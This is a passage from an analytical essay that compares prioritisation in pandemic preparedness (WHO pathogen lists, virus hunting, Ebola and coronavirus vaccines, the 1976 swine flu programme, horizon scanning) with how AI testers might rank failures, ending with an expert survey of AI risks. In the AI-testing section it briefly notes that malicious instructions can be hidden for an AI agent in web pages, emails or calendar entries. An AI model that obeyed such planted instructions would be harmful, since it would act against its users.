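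"Pathogen X" still means an unknown pathogen, but the panels also proposed candidates for it. These pathogens pose no international threat now but could if their biology or the way they spread changed in a plausible way. One is the Bombali virus, a relative of Ebola that has caused no known human infections.

HIV, dengue and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* are on both of WHO's lists, so the two rules sometimes lead to the same choice. But WHO does not rank the entries on one list against those on the other, so a funder who can afford only one vaccine programme cannot use the lists to choose between tuberculosis and Nipah.

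### The streetlight effect

WHO also warns of a bias called the "streetlight effect", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is there. The priority pathogens are ones that scientists have already studied well. Research on prototypes broadens the search somewhat, but a dangerous pathogen could still circulate unnoticed in places such as regions with many wild species and few laboratories.

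*How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes, 2021) shows how strong this bias can be. Within the influenza family, 97% of papers deal with two species, while more than half of the family's known diversity comes from 17 publications. In 2008, about 90% of known fish viruses caused disease in fish. By 2020, less than 20% did, because researchers had started to sample healthy fish.

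WHO recommends supporting some research on every pathogen family, whatever its apparent risk, and CEPI (2024) joined it in calling on governments to do so. This reduces the chance of overlooking a threat, but it makes the list less useful for setting priorities. A funder with money for three projects has to choose from more than 30 priority pathogens and a set of prototypes, while also being advised to neglect no family.

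The endemic list can also overlook neglected diseases. A pathogen normally needs a candidate vaccine in human trials to be considered, so a disease that developers have ignored may never get a score.

### The dispute over virus hunting

One way to deal with unexplored areas is to search them. From 2009 to 2020, the American aid agency USAID funded PREDICT, a programme led by the University of California, Davis, that sampled wild animals to find dangerous viruses before they reached people. It cost more than $200 million, according to UC Davis' *Global Aggies*. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA, 2020) reported that by the end of field work in 2019, PREDICT had identified about 1,100 viruses, supported 60 laboratories and trained 6,200 people in 30 countries.

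In 2018 people from PREDICT and several other organisations proposed the much bigger Global Virome Project in *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson and colleagues, 2018). The project would catalogue animal viruses around the world at a cost of $1.2 billion over ten years.

Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who study how viruses evolve, objected in *Nature* that June. According to extracts in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they expected such surveys to advance biology but thought they would be "of little practical value" against outbreaks. They wanted the money spent on real-time surveillance of people, with sequencing equipment and trained staff in poorer regions too, so that doctors could identify a new virus within days. Wille and colleagues later added that scientists know too little about most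 viruses to score their risk. One public tool ranked a coronavirus 21st when scientists had only short fragments of its genetic code.

Supporters of the project replied by pointing to the cost of COVID-19. Fonseca and Morel (2023), in *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects*, cite an estimate of $16 trillion. At that cost, the project would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 13,000 chance of preventing one such pandemic. But the same calculation would justify almost any measure against pandemics, including better surveillance, so it doesn't show which to fund first. Fonseca and Morel also counted 96 papers that supported the project and 13 that opposed it. But they counted as a supporter anyone who stressed the importance of surveillance for prevention, which the critics Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen had also done. Morel had also helped propose the project.

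Carlson, Farrell and colleagues (2021) offer a better defence in *The future of zoonotic risk prediction*. They accept that nobody can forecast exactly when and where the next outbreak will begin, but argue that outbreaks follow patterns. A 2017 study predicted that most undiscovered relatives of the SARS virus would be in southern China and Southeast Asia, and linked wildlife markets to higher rates of coronavirus infection in bats. Carlson and colleagues call this reasonably prescient. But the study's forecast was about a virus family and a region, and the original SARS outbreak had already drawn attention to both.

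Virus hunting has a poor record of leading to vaccines. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) reports that PREDICT's half a million samples yielded only one new virus known to cause disease in people. PREDICT's researchers found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak. Of roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, scientists had found 11 in animals or insects before the first cluster of human cases. Three of these, mpox, Zika and Rift Valley fever, went on to cause major outbreaks. Zika and Rift Valley fever still have no licensed human vaccine, and doctors had to use smallpox vaccines against mpox.

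Scientists had discovered all 11 viruses by 1989, so these cases are weak evidence about what a modern programme could do. PREDICT's viruses have also had only a few years to cause an outbreak. The evidence that vaccine development is not held back by a lack of known targets is more persuasive. Ten of the 26 viral families that infect people have no approved human vaccine. Only two of the seven international emergencies that WHO declared from 2009 to 2022 involved a new virus, and both viruses came from well-studied families. This evidence weakens the case for cataloguing individual viruses and supports WHO's decision to prepare for whole families.

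Jonna Mazet, who directed PREDICT, is still certain that the approach works and wishes it had grown fast enough to find the COVID-19 virus in time. The UC Davis One Health Institute says the programme found evidence that people in rural China were being exposed to relatives of the SARS virus. It also says that general-purpose tests from PREDICT helped several countries detect their first COVID-19 cases before a specific test existed. These benefits are real, but they came from testing people and equipping laboratories, which is close to what Holmes and his co-authors had asked for.

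Virus hunting is also risky because researchers can be infected by the viruses they are looking for. USAID planned a $125 million successor to PREDICT but abandoned it before field work began. The BMJ's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite a pandemic* reports that sceptics of the project included White House officials.

Surveillance of people has weaknesses too. It misses mild infections and patients who never reach a clinic, and a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Mpox cases had been rising in parts of Africa for decades, but the disease attracted little international attention until it spread worldwide in 2022. Surveillance is also expensive. The Boston Globe's *How foreign aid cuts are setting the stage for future outbreaks* reports that USAID invested about $900 million in laboratories and emergency response in 2023, and that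 the American government cut such work in 2025.

A compromise is to test people who work with animals, as *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* (2021) proposes. Finding an animal virus in a farm worker's airway shows that the virus can reach humans. The finding is a precursor in the sense used in the earlier worked example, and it gives scientists a reason to study that virus before thousands of others.

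### Where the comparison with AI testing holds and breaks

AI testers also have limited budgets. Like WHO, they could rank current failures and predicted failures in separate lists, with different criteria for each. They would still have to decide how to divide their staff between the two lists, and WHO has no rule for that.

AI failures come in families too. Someone can hide malicious instructions for an AI agent in a web page, an email or a calendar entry, and a defence that works against one may work against the others. Testers could therefore study one case thoroughly as a prototype. But viruses in a family resemble each other because they share ancestors, whereas people group AI failures by how they look from outside. Two failures that look alike may have different causes, and then a fix for one will not help with the other, as with WHO's bacteria. Testers can check whether a fix works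 across a family by trying it on several members.

The comparison is limited because AI developers can study their systems more easily than virologists can study new viruses. Virologists have to search for an unknown virus among millions of animals, and they cannot infect people to see what it does. AI developers build the systems they test, so they can run a model thousands of times, give it tools, and put it in a simulated version of the dangerous situation before releasing it. They can also retrain it or keep it off the market. PREDICT's low yield is therefore a poor argument against testing AI systems for failures that have not happened. The slow progress on Zika vaccines is more relevant, because finding a dangerous ability in a model, like identifying a dangerous virus, does not by itself produce a safeguard.

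AI systems also change much faster than most known pathogens. In its plan for the revision, WHO hoped to replace its 2018 list in the first half of 2023, but the new list came out in mid-2024. That delay was tolerable because Ebola and Lassa fever still posed much the same threats. The abilities of AI systems can change within months, so testers who revised their priorities every six years would be ranking the dangers of models that few people still used.

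## Vaccines prepared before an outbreak: Ebola, coronaviruses and swine flu

A vaccine is a safeguard that takes a long time to develop. Developers design it and test it on animals, then give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for side effects (phase 1) and to a larger group to study doses and immune responses (phase 2). In phase 3 they test whether it prevents the disease in people at risk of catching it. Developers can complete the earlier steps and make doses before an outbreak, but they can't measure protection against a disease that nobody is catching.

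Work on vaccines for Ebola and SARS stopped partway for lack of money, and the epidemics that followed show roughly how much time was lost by not finishing it. In 1976 the United States went much further and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

### Ebola: nine years without a human trial

In 2005, Canadian and American scientists reported that a new vaccine had protected every monkey they exposed to Ebola. They had made it by adding an Ebola surface protein to a livestock virus, so that the immune system could learn to recognise Ebola without being exposed to the Ebola virus itself. According to a New York Times report carried by NEWS.am, the scientists thought tests in people might start within two years and the vaccine could be ready for licensing by 2010 or 2011. The first human trials began in the autumn of 2014.

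Until then, each Ebola outbreak had infected a few hundred people at most. According to a history of the vaccine published by IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer, drug companies had no prospect of recovering their costs, and sporadic outbreaks gave them few chances to test anything. In 2010 the Canadian government sold the licensing rights to a small Iowa firm for $205,000, Maclean's reported, and again little happened. But Canada had paid for a batch of doses pure enough for human trials, and these were in storage when the next outbreak began.

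That outbreak was in West Africa, and WHO learned of it in March 2014. By 2016 the epidemic had caused about 29,000 cases (Woolsey and Geisbert, 2021, *Current state of Ebola virus vaccines*) and killed more than 11,000 people.

The trial that showed the vaccine worked started in Guinea on 23 March 2015. Cases were already falling, so few people chosen at random would have been exposed to the virus. The researchers therefore used "ring vaccination" (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017, *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*). Whenever a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a ring. The researchers randomly assigned each ring to be offered the vaccine immediately or 21 days later. They ruled out a placebo because many people in Guinea and abroad objected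 to leaving anyone at risk unprotected when a promising vaccine was available (*The ring vaccination trial*).

They counted only cases that began at least ten days after the draw, since people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. In the 51 rings vaccinated immediately, none of the 2,119 people who received the vaccine fell ill after that point. In the 47 delayed rings, 16 eligible people did, across seven rings. If the vaccine had done nothing, the chance that all seven affected rings would be delayed ones would have been about 1 in 220.

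The estimated efficacy was 100%, but with so few cases the data were compatible with an efficacy as low as 69%. The two groups were also slightly mismatched, because people who had accepted the vaccine were compared with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including those who would have refused it. Still, the virus did reach the immediate rings, where seven eligible people who never had the vaccine fell ill.

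This trial started a year after the first report to WHO. According to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), WHO took 138 days to declare an international emergency, and more than 160 days passed before the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine. The safety trials and the preparations in Guinea took up most of the rest of the year. If someone had run the safety trials in 2010, the researchers would still have needed time to choose a design, get approval and train staff, so this would have shortened the twelve months by perhaps four to six. The trial would then have started in the autumn of 2014, when the epidemic was near its height. The late start also limited what researchers could learn. According to *Development of Pandemic Vaccines*, a case study of this vaccine, two other trials could not measure efficacy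 as planned because the outbreak was waning.

### The species that seemed least likely to return

The vaccine, now sold as Ervebo, is licensed against only one of the four Ebola species that cause severe disease in people. Another species, Bundibugyo, caused its first known outbreak in 2007. Thomas Geisbert, a virologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch, helped to develop a vaccine against it, and in 2014 his team showed that the vaccine worked in monkeys, according to Houston Public Media's *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026). National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won’t help this Ebola outbreak* reports that the Bundibugyo vaccine never got the investment it needed for a licence, because most outbreaks involved other species. Geisbert says in *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf* that researchers had wrongly guessed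 that Bundibugyo was the species least likely to appear.

In 2026 Bundibugyo ebolavirus caused an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 30 November the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

The response was much faster than in 2014. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. An efficacy trial of Ervebo began in October, in the hope that it would protect against a related virus. On 30 November the trial added the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo. This was a new vaccine from the University of Oxford, built with the same technology as Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, rather than the type that Geisbert had tested on monkeys. The Serum Institute of India had taken 14 days to make enough of it for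 the first human trials. Having a method that a factory could adapt in two weeks seems to have helped more than having a finished design but no doses.

Lurie and Kelland credit this speed to investments made before the outbreak. Both work for CEPI, which made many of those investments and was asking for another $128 million. Still, they admit that the speed had not changed the course of the epidemic, and they note that contact tracing and case reporting in the affected area were too weak for an effective vaccine rollout.

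### Coronaviruses: what early research sped up

SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800 before isolation and quarantine stopped it. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi of Baylor College of Medicine led a team that developed a vaccine, which protected laboratory animals. By 2016 the team was ready to test it in people, but funders had moved on to MERS, Ebola and Zika, as Texas Monthly (2020) reported. Hotez later told Congress that he could not attract public or private money for trials because nobody was catching SARS any more. The French company Sanofi also shelved a SARS vaccine, according to Fortune (2020).

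Nobody knows whether these vaccines would have protected people against COVID-19, which is caused by a different virus. But a small human trial would have given developers in 2020 some evidence about the safety of coronavirus vaccines. Some vaccines against respiratory viruses can make a later infection worse, and Hotez's team had designed theirs to reduce this danger.

Research on MERS turned out to matter more. The disease has remained rare, with 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths since 2012, and still has no approved vaccine, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. Antibodies work best when they recognise the spike's shape before fusion, but a spike made for a vaccine tends to flip into the later shape. Before 2020, researchers at the US National Institutes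 of Health found that they could hold the spike in its earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, a stiffer one. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* reports that the same change stabilises the spikes of MERS and SARS.

When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine designers already knew which protein to use and how to modify it. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* says the MERS work paved the way for Moderna's vaccine, which contains the two prolines. The first volunteer received it in mid-March, about two months after the genome was published. The MERS research helped but wasn't essential, since Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine used an unmodified spike and also protected people.

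The timing in the three epidemics was roughly as follows:

| | Ebola, West Africa | Bundibugyo, Congo | COVID-19, Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready beforehand | Vaccine tested in monkeys, some doses | Adaptable vaccine methods, Ervebo for a related virus | Spike design, adaptable vaccine method |
| First dose in a volunteer | More than 160 days | 80 days | About 65 days |
| Start of efficacy trial | 12 months | 5 to 6 months (Ervebo), nearly 7 (new vaccine) | 6 to 7 months |

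The count starts at the first reported case for the two Ebola epidemics and at the genome's publication for COVID-19. Other factors also differed, especially funding, so the table can't isolate the effect of preparation.

The early research did little to shorten the steps after vaccine design. Moderna's vaccine reached the American public in December 2020, and most of the preceding eleven months went into trials. An efficacy trial can't end until enough volunteers have fallen ill, however much researchers knew beforehand. Manufacturing was a separate problem. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Department of Pediatrics*, Hotez and Bottazzi's technology led to two cheap vaccines, with more than 100 million doses given in India and Indonesia. India did not authorise the first of them until the end of 2021.

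### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had caught a swine flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected, and almost nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. But by March, searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad had found no further spread from person to person.

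*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary ordered to learn from the episode, is the best account of what followed. The CDC's expert committee met on 10 March. Most members put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but kept these figures to themselves because they considered them personal judgments rather than science. Few expected a disease as deadly as the 1918 flu. If the chance of spread was 2% and the chance of such severity was also 2%, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

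The uncertainty disappeared as the message went up the hierarchy. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo to the health secretary, David Mathews. Mathews then told the budget director that, according to projections, the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

The decision whether to produce a swine flu vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the industry was about to slaughter its roosters and could not then have resumed production for several months. Sencer's memo combined this decision with whether to vaccinate everyone, which could have been decided later.

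Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea because immunity took two weeks to develop, and air travel could carry the virus across the country in that time. Officials also worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine was in a refrigerator.

Congress provided $135 million for the programme, which vaccinated more than 40 million people between 1 October and 16 December. In that time doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

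In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis or death. More reports followed, and the government suspended the programme. An early estimate put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a similar figure for 1976, about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. At these rates, vaccinating 45 million people would mean about 450 extra cases and just over 20 deaths.

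The trials that summer had little chance of finding this. By the rule of three, a trial needs about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 100,000 people. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so a single case would not have shown that the vaccine caused it.

### Whether vaccinating early was a bad bet

The decision may have been right when it was made in March, even though the programme is remembered as a fiasco. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a moderate pandemic would kill 50,000 Americans, that vaccinating everyone beforehand would save 25,000 of them, and that stockpiling the vaccine until a second outbreak would save 15,000. If the pandemic came, vaccinating early would save 10,000 more lives than stockpiling. At one death per 2 million vaccinations, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would kill about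 107 people. The expected number of extra lives saved equals the number of vaccine deaths when the chance of a pandemic is 107 in 10,000, or about 1.1%.

Given the committee's private odds of 2% to 20%, vaccinating early was therefore defensible, although nobody in March could have known the right figure for side effects. By December, after months of close surveillance had found almost no cases, the odds must have been much lower and may well have fallen below 1%. Nobody could say how far they had fallen, because nobody had stated the original odds. President Ford heard both in March and in the summer that the probability was "unknown".

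In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have made the vaccine at once but decided separately whether to use it, based on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They wish the experts had put numbers on their judgments, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. If experts refuse, as many doctors did, officials can instead ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would make them change course, and to what. Neustadt and Fineberg also blame Sencer for concentrating on the worst case when almost everyone had told him that a pandemic would probably not happen.

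Waiting for a trigger was also risky, because even at its peak the programme vaccinated only 6.4 million people a week, which is far too slow to protect a whole country once flu is spreading. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that people would have moved faster with a visible threat, and report that some sceptical state officials said they could have planned and finished the job within two months. This is plausible but untested, and the officials had an interest in saying so.

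Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still defended it thirty years later. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the programme's cost was trivial compared with that of a pandemic. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They don't consider that a false alarm can make people less likely to trust the next warning. Fineberg told WNYC Studios that officials in this position face blame whatever they do, but that their long-term credibility also matters.

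### Preparing and acting

Preparing for a forecast harm means doing work that a team can stop without having hurt or restricted many people, such as designing a vaccine, giving it to a few dozen volunteers and storing doses. Vaccinating 40 million people is acting on the forecast, which means imposing a burden or a risk on the public before anyone knows whether the harm will come.

Preparation is often cheap, but not always. Of the $134 million that Sencer requested, $100 million was for the vaccine itself, so stockpiling the vaccine without giving it to people would have saved only about a quarter of the money. The more important benefit was that officials could still have decided not to use the vaccine, which would have spared most of the people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome.

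AI developers need a stronger forecast to withhold a model from millions of users than to build an evaluation, because withholding a model is action and building an evaluation is only preparation. The thresholds in safety frameworks could serve as the trigger for action that the swine flu programme lacked, provided developers set them before seeing the evaluation results and say what evidence would make them relax a restriction.

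### The shelved vaccines nobody remembers

Given this distinction, the usual complaint about the Ebola vaccine looks only partly right. Before 2014 scientists knew of roughly 2,400 Ebola cases in almost forty years, while tuberculosis was killing more than a million people every year. A funder had good reason not to pay for a licence and a large stockpile. Leaving doses in storage for years without a small safety trial is harder to excuse, since the trial was the obvious next step and delay in an epidemic was bound to do harm. The case for a SARS vaccine trial in 2016 was weaker because the virus had disappeared, but stronger because two dangerous coronaviruses had reached people within ten years. Hotez and Bottazzi were not altogether surprised by a third.

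Even this limited criticism relies on cases picked with hindsight, because journalists write about a shelved vaccine when its disease comes back. In a 2005 study, scientists protected monkeys from both Ebola and the related Marburg virus. Marburg outbreaks stayed small over the next twenty years, and few people outside the field have heard of the Marburg vaccine. A fair test of the criticism has to include all the candidates that looked equally promising at the time.

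Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were 20 such vaccines, that each needed a $5 million safety trial, and that one of the 20 diseases later caused a large epidemic in which the head start saved 3,000 lives. Nobody could have known in advance which disease it would be, so saving those lives meant paying for all 20 trials, at a total of $100 million, or about $33,000 per life. Counting only the trial for that disease would give less than $1,700 per life. If malaria nets save a life for around $5,000, which is close to common estimates, nets are a better purchase than the 20 trials, even though the one trial counted alone would look much cheaper than nets.

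The sum leaves out the economic damage of an epidemic, which can be enormous. It also counts the 20 vaccines as separate projects, although such projects usually overlap. Judged only by the number of MERS cases, research on a MERS vaccine was a poor investment. It proved useful because what scientists learned about the MERS spike protein also applied to a virus that nobody had seen yet.

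## How horizon scanning picks out early threats, and how often it is right

Scientists could start early on vaccines for Ebola and MERS because both viruses had already infected people. A threat that has not yet harmed anyone is harder to prepare for, because somebody has to notice it first. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes horizon scanning as a systematic search for threats and opportunities that could become important in the medium or long term but that few people in the field have recognised. AI testers who follow forecasts need a method like this, because they can only rank failures that somebody has thought of.

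William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has led an annual scan of conservation issues since 2009. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, trace the idea to biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how this might affect the environment, and the harm became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have seen the issue coming if they had been looking.

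### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

The method has changed little over the years. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe the latest round. Twenty-six scientists, conservation practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, ideally little known, that might affect wildlife within five to ten years. They found these through their own reading and by consulting about 700 people. The organisers received 96 suggestions, ruled out six and merged duplicates, which left 88.

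Each participant then scored all 88 issues alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, for novelty and possible effect. Because people tire towards the end of a long list, the organisers randomly assigned participants one of three versions, each in a different order. They turned the scores into ranks and removed issues that more than 55% of participants had already heard of, though participants could, and did, argue for keeping an issue. The organisers took 35 issues to a workshop. Beforehand, each participant looked into four or five issues that others had submitted. The group discussed every issue, and each participant scored it again straight afterwards. The 15 issues with the best median rank made the final list.

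The organisers use the median because one enthusiast can distort an average. Suppose five people rank one issue 1st, 30th, 32nd, 35th and 40th, and another 24th, 25th, 28th, 33rd and 34th. The second issue has the better median, 28 against 32, but the first has the better average, 27.6 against 28.8, only because one person ranked it 1st.

The 2026 list includes the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind in Ukraine, the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland, and "mirror" cells, built from reversed versions of natural molecules, which might evade immune systems. Sutherland and his co-authors explain that it leaves out the recent cuts in conservation funding because they are already happening and widely discussed. This is a pure form of forecast-driven prioritization, because a harm becomes ineligible once it is common and well known. Such a scan is a good way to find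 new candidates, but it doesn't help decide how much effort to take from old problems.

The participants also give no probabilities. Sutherland, Dias and colleagues say in *A horizon scan of emerging global biological conservation issues for 2020* that they aim to identify issues societies may need to respond to, not to predict outcomes. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the scans' accuracy hard to assess afterwards.

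### How the first list turned out

In *Ten years on*, the organisers (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 15 issues from the first scan through the scientific literature and the news media. They judged that five had become prominent and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, while six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. By this count, 11 of the 15 had at least moderate effects. Sutherland and Ockendon summarised the results a little more favourably, saying that almost all the issues had increased in importance.

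The reviewers also looked at what 12 conservation organisations were doing. The share working on an issue had risen for nine issues and fallen for six, which is a less impressive result.

Eleven out of 15 is hard to judge without knowing how many of the candidates the panel rejected in 2009 also grew. If most did, the scoring added little, and the review's published summary does not report this comparison. Coverage in journals and newspapers measures attention, which can rise without any change in the harm, and the scan itself may have attracted some of it. Eight of the review's nine authors had also written the first scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010), so they knew the subject well but were assessing their own work.

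A review that starts from a scan's list of threats also cannot count the threats that the scan missed. Identifying a threat but missing its effects can be just as harmful. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that, before COVID-19, the country's 2020 scan listed diseases that spread from animals to people but did not consider how a pandemic would affect conservation work.

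Two issues from the 2016 scan show why it is hard to judge whether a forecast was right. One was "artificial superintelligence", which the 2026 scan reports has developed rapidly, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process recordings and draw maps. None of these tools is a superintelligence, and the heading is so broad that almost any progress in AI would count as a success. The other issue was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreats. An international agreement that bans such fishing for at least 16 years came into force in 2021, so the harm has not happened. A reviewer who counted only harms that came true would mark this warning as wrong, although it may have been the most useful one on the list. AI testers will have the same difficulty with any failure that they forecast and then prevent.

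Horizon scans are inexpensive enough that they can be worth running even if several issues on a list never materialise. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000. The required accuracy depends on what people do with an entry. Watching an issue for a year takes almost no effort, while building a test for it may take months. Sutherland and Ockendon also find that the most successful issues are specific, such as lionfish invading the Atlantic, because vague ones are difficult to respond to.

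A larger weakness is that organisations often ignore the results. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* attributes this to the gap between the scans and an organisation's existing priorities. It proposes that each organisation review the issues and state in advance which events would cause it to act. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended the same remedy after the swine flu programme.

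### Britain's plans for the wrong pandemic

Governments scan for threats too. The British government publishes a national risk register, which lists possible emergencies with estimates of how likely and damaging each one is. For each emergency, officials write a "reasonable worst case", a severe but believable version that departments use to decide how much to prepare.

Both influenza and new infectious diseases were on the register before COVID-19. In the 2017 edition, the worst case for pandemic influenza was up to 750,000 deaths. For a new infectious disease, it was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

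The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because officials had planned mainly for influenza. They assumed they could not stop an influenza virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The country was much less prepared to contain a different virus by testing, tracing and isolating people on a large scale.

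Through horizon scanning, officials had identified the right kind of threat, but they misjudged how much harm it could do. They based their worst case for a new disease on earlier outbreaks such as SARS and MERS, which had barely affected Britain. In effect, they used a forecast to choose which threats to list but judged the severity of those threats by past harm.

Planning for a single scenario also leaves out the rare outcomes that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new disease has a 95% chance of killing 100 people and a 5% chance of killing 200,000. The average is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,095 deaths, about a hundred times the toll in the likelier case. The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk. It also found groupthink among the government's advisers and proposed bringing in outsiders to challenge them.

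It was sensible for the planners to put influenza first, because it had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years or so and no coronavirus was known to have caused one. It was much less sensible to assume that a new disease would stay small. Quarantine had stopped SARS, but nothing guaranteed that the next virus would be as easy to contain. AI testers can make the same mistake if they write one threat model for each danger and base it on the incidents they have already seen.

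### A survey of 272 AI experts

The largest attempt to rank AI risks by expert opinion used the Delphi method, as WHO's panels did for pathogens. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons.

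The team asked experts about 24 areas of risk, which earlier researchers had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. The areas range from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to weapons, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, then assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts. Experts rated only the areas they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

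"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic safeguards, five areas stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the five areas with the highest average severity:

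| Area of risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

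### Whether the list helps anyone choose a test

A threshold that three quarters of the items pass doesn't help much in choosing among them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, lists as its first finding that 18 areas passed. In the full paper, Saeri and colleagues explain that 10% is only a reference level for comparing answers, and that small changes in the definitions could move an area across it. They also warn readers not to combine the figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but the areas overlap and their causes are related.

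The order within the list is not much more reliable. The 95% intervals of the top five areas all overlap. Different groups of experts also rated different areas, so part of the difference between two areas' ratings may be due to who rated them.

The definition of catastrophe causes another problem. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run, partly because some of these risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years. If experts added up losses over several years, a steady harm already under way could count as a catastrophe, as would a sudden attack that kills a million people. The same 10% chance of catastrophe might then be a reason to test for a common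 failure or for one that nobody has seen.

A tester also could not start work on most of these headings. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with a chatbot. No test of a model can directly measure a race between companies or the centralization of power, because these are not properties of a model. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and they acknowledge that a ranking by danger alone is not a cost-benefit analysis.

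Two other parts of the survey are more useful for this purpose. The first is how much safeguards reduce each risk. In the worked example at the start, the team chose between projects by the harm each would prevent, and the drop from the first column of figures to the last is a rough estimate of the harm prevented. By this estimate, pragmatic safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. The estimate is very rough because each expert imagined different safeguards, and because a risk that starts higher can fall by more points.

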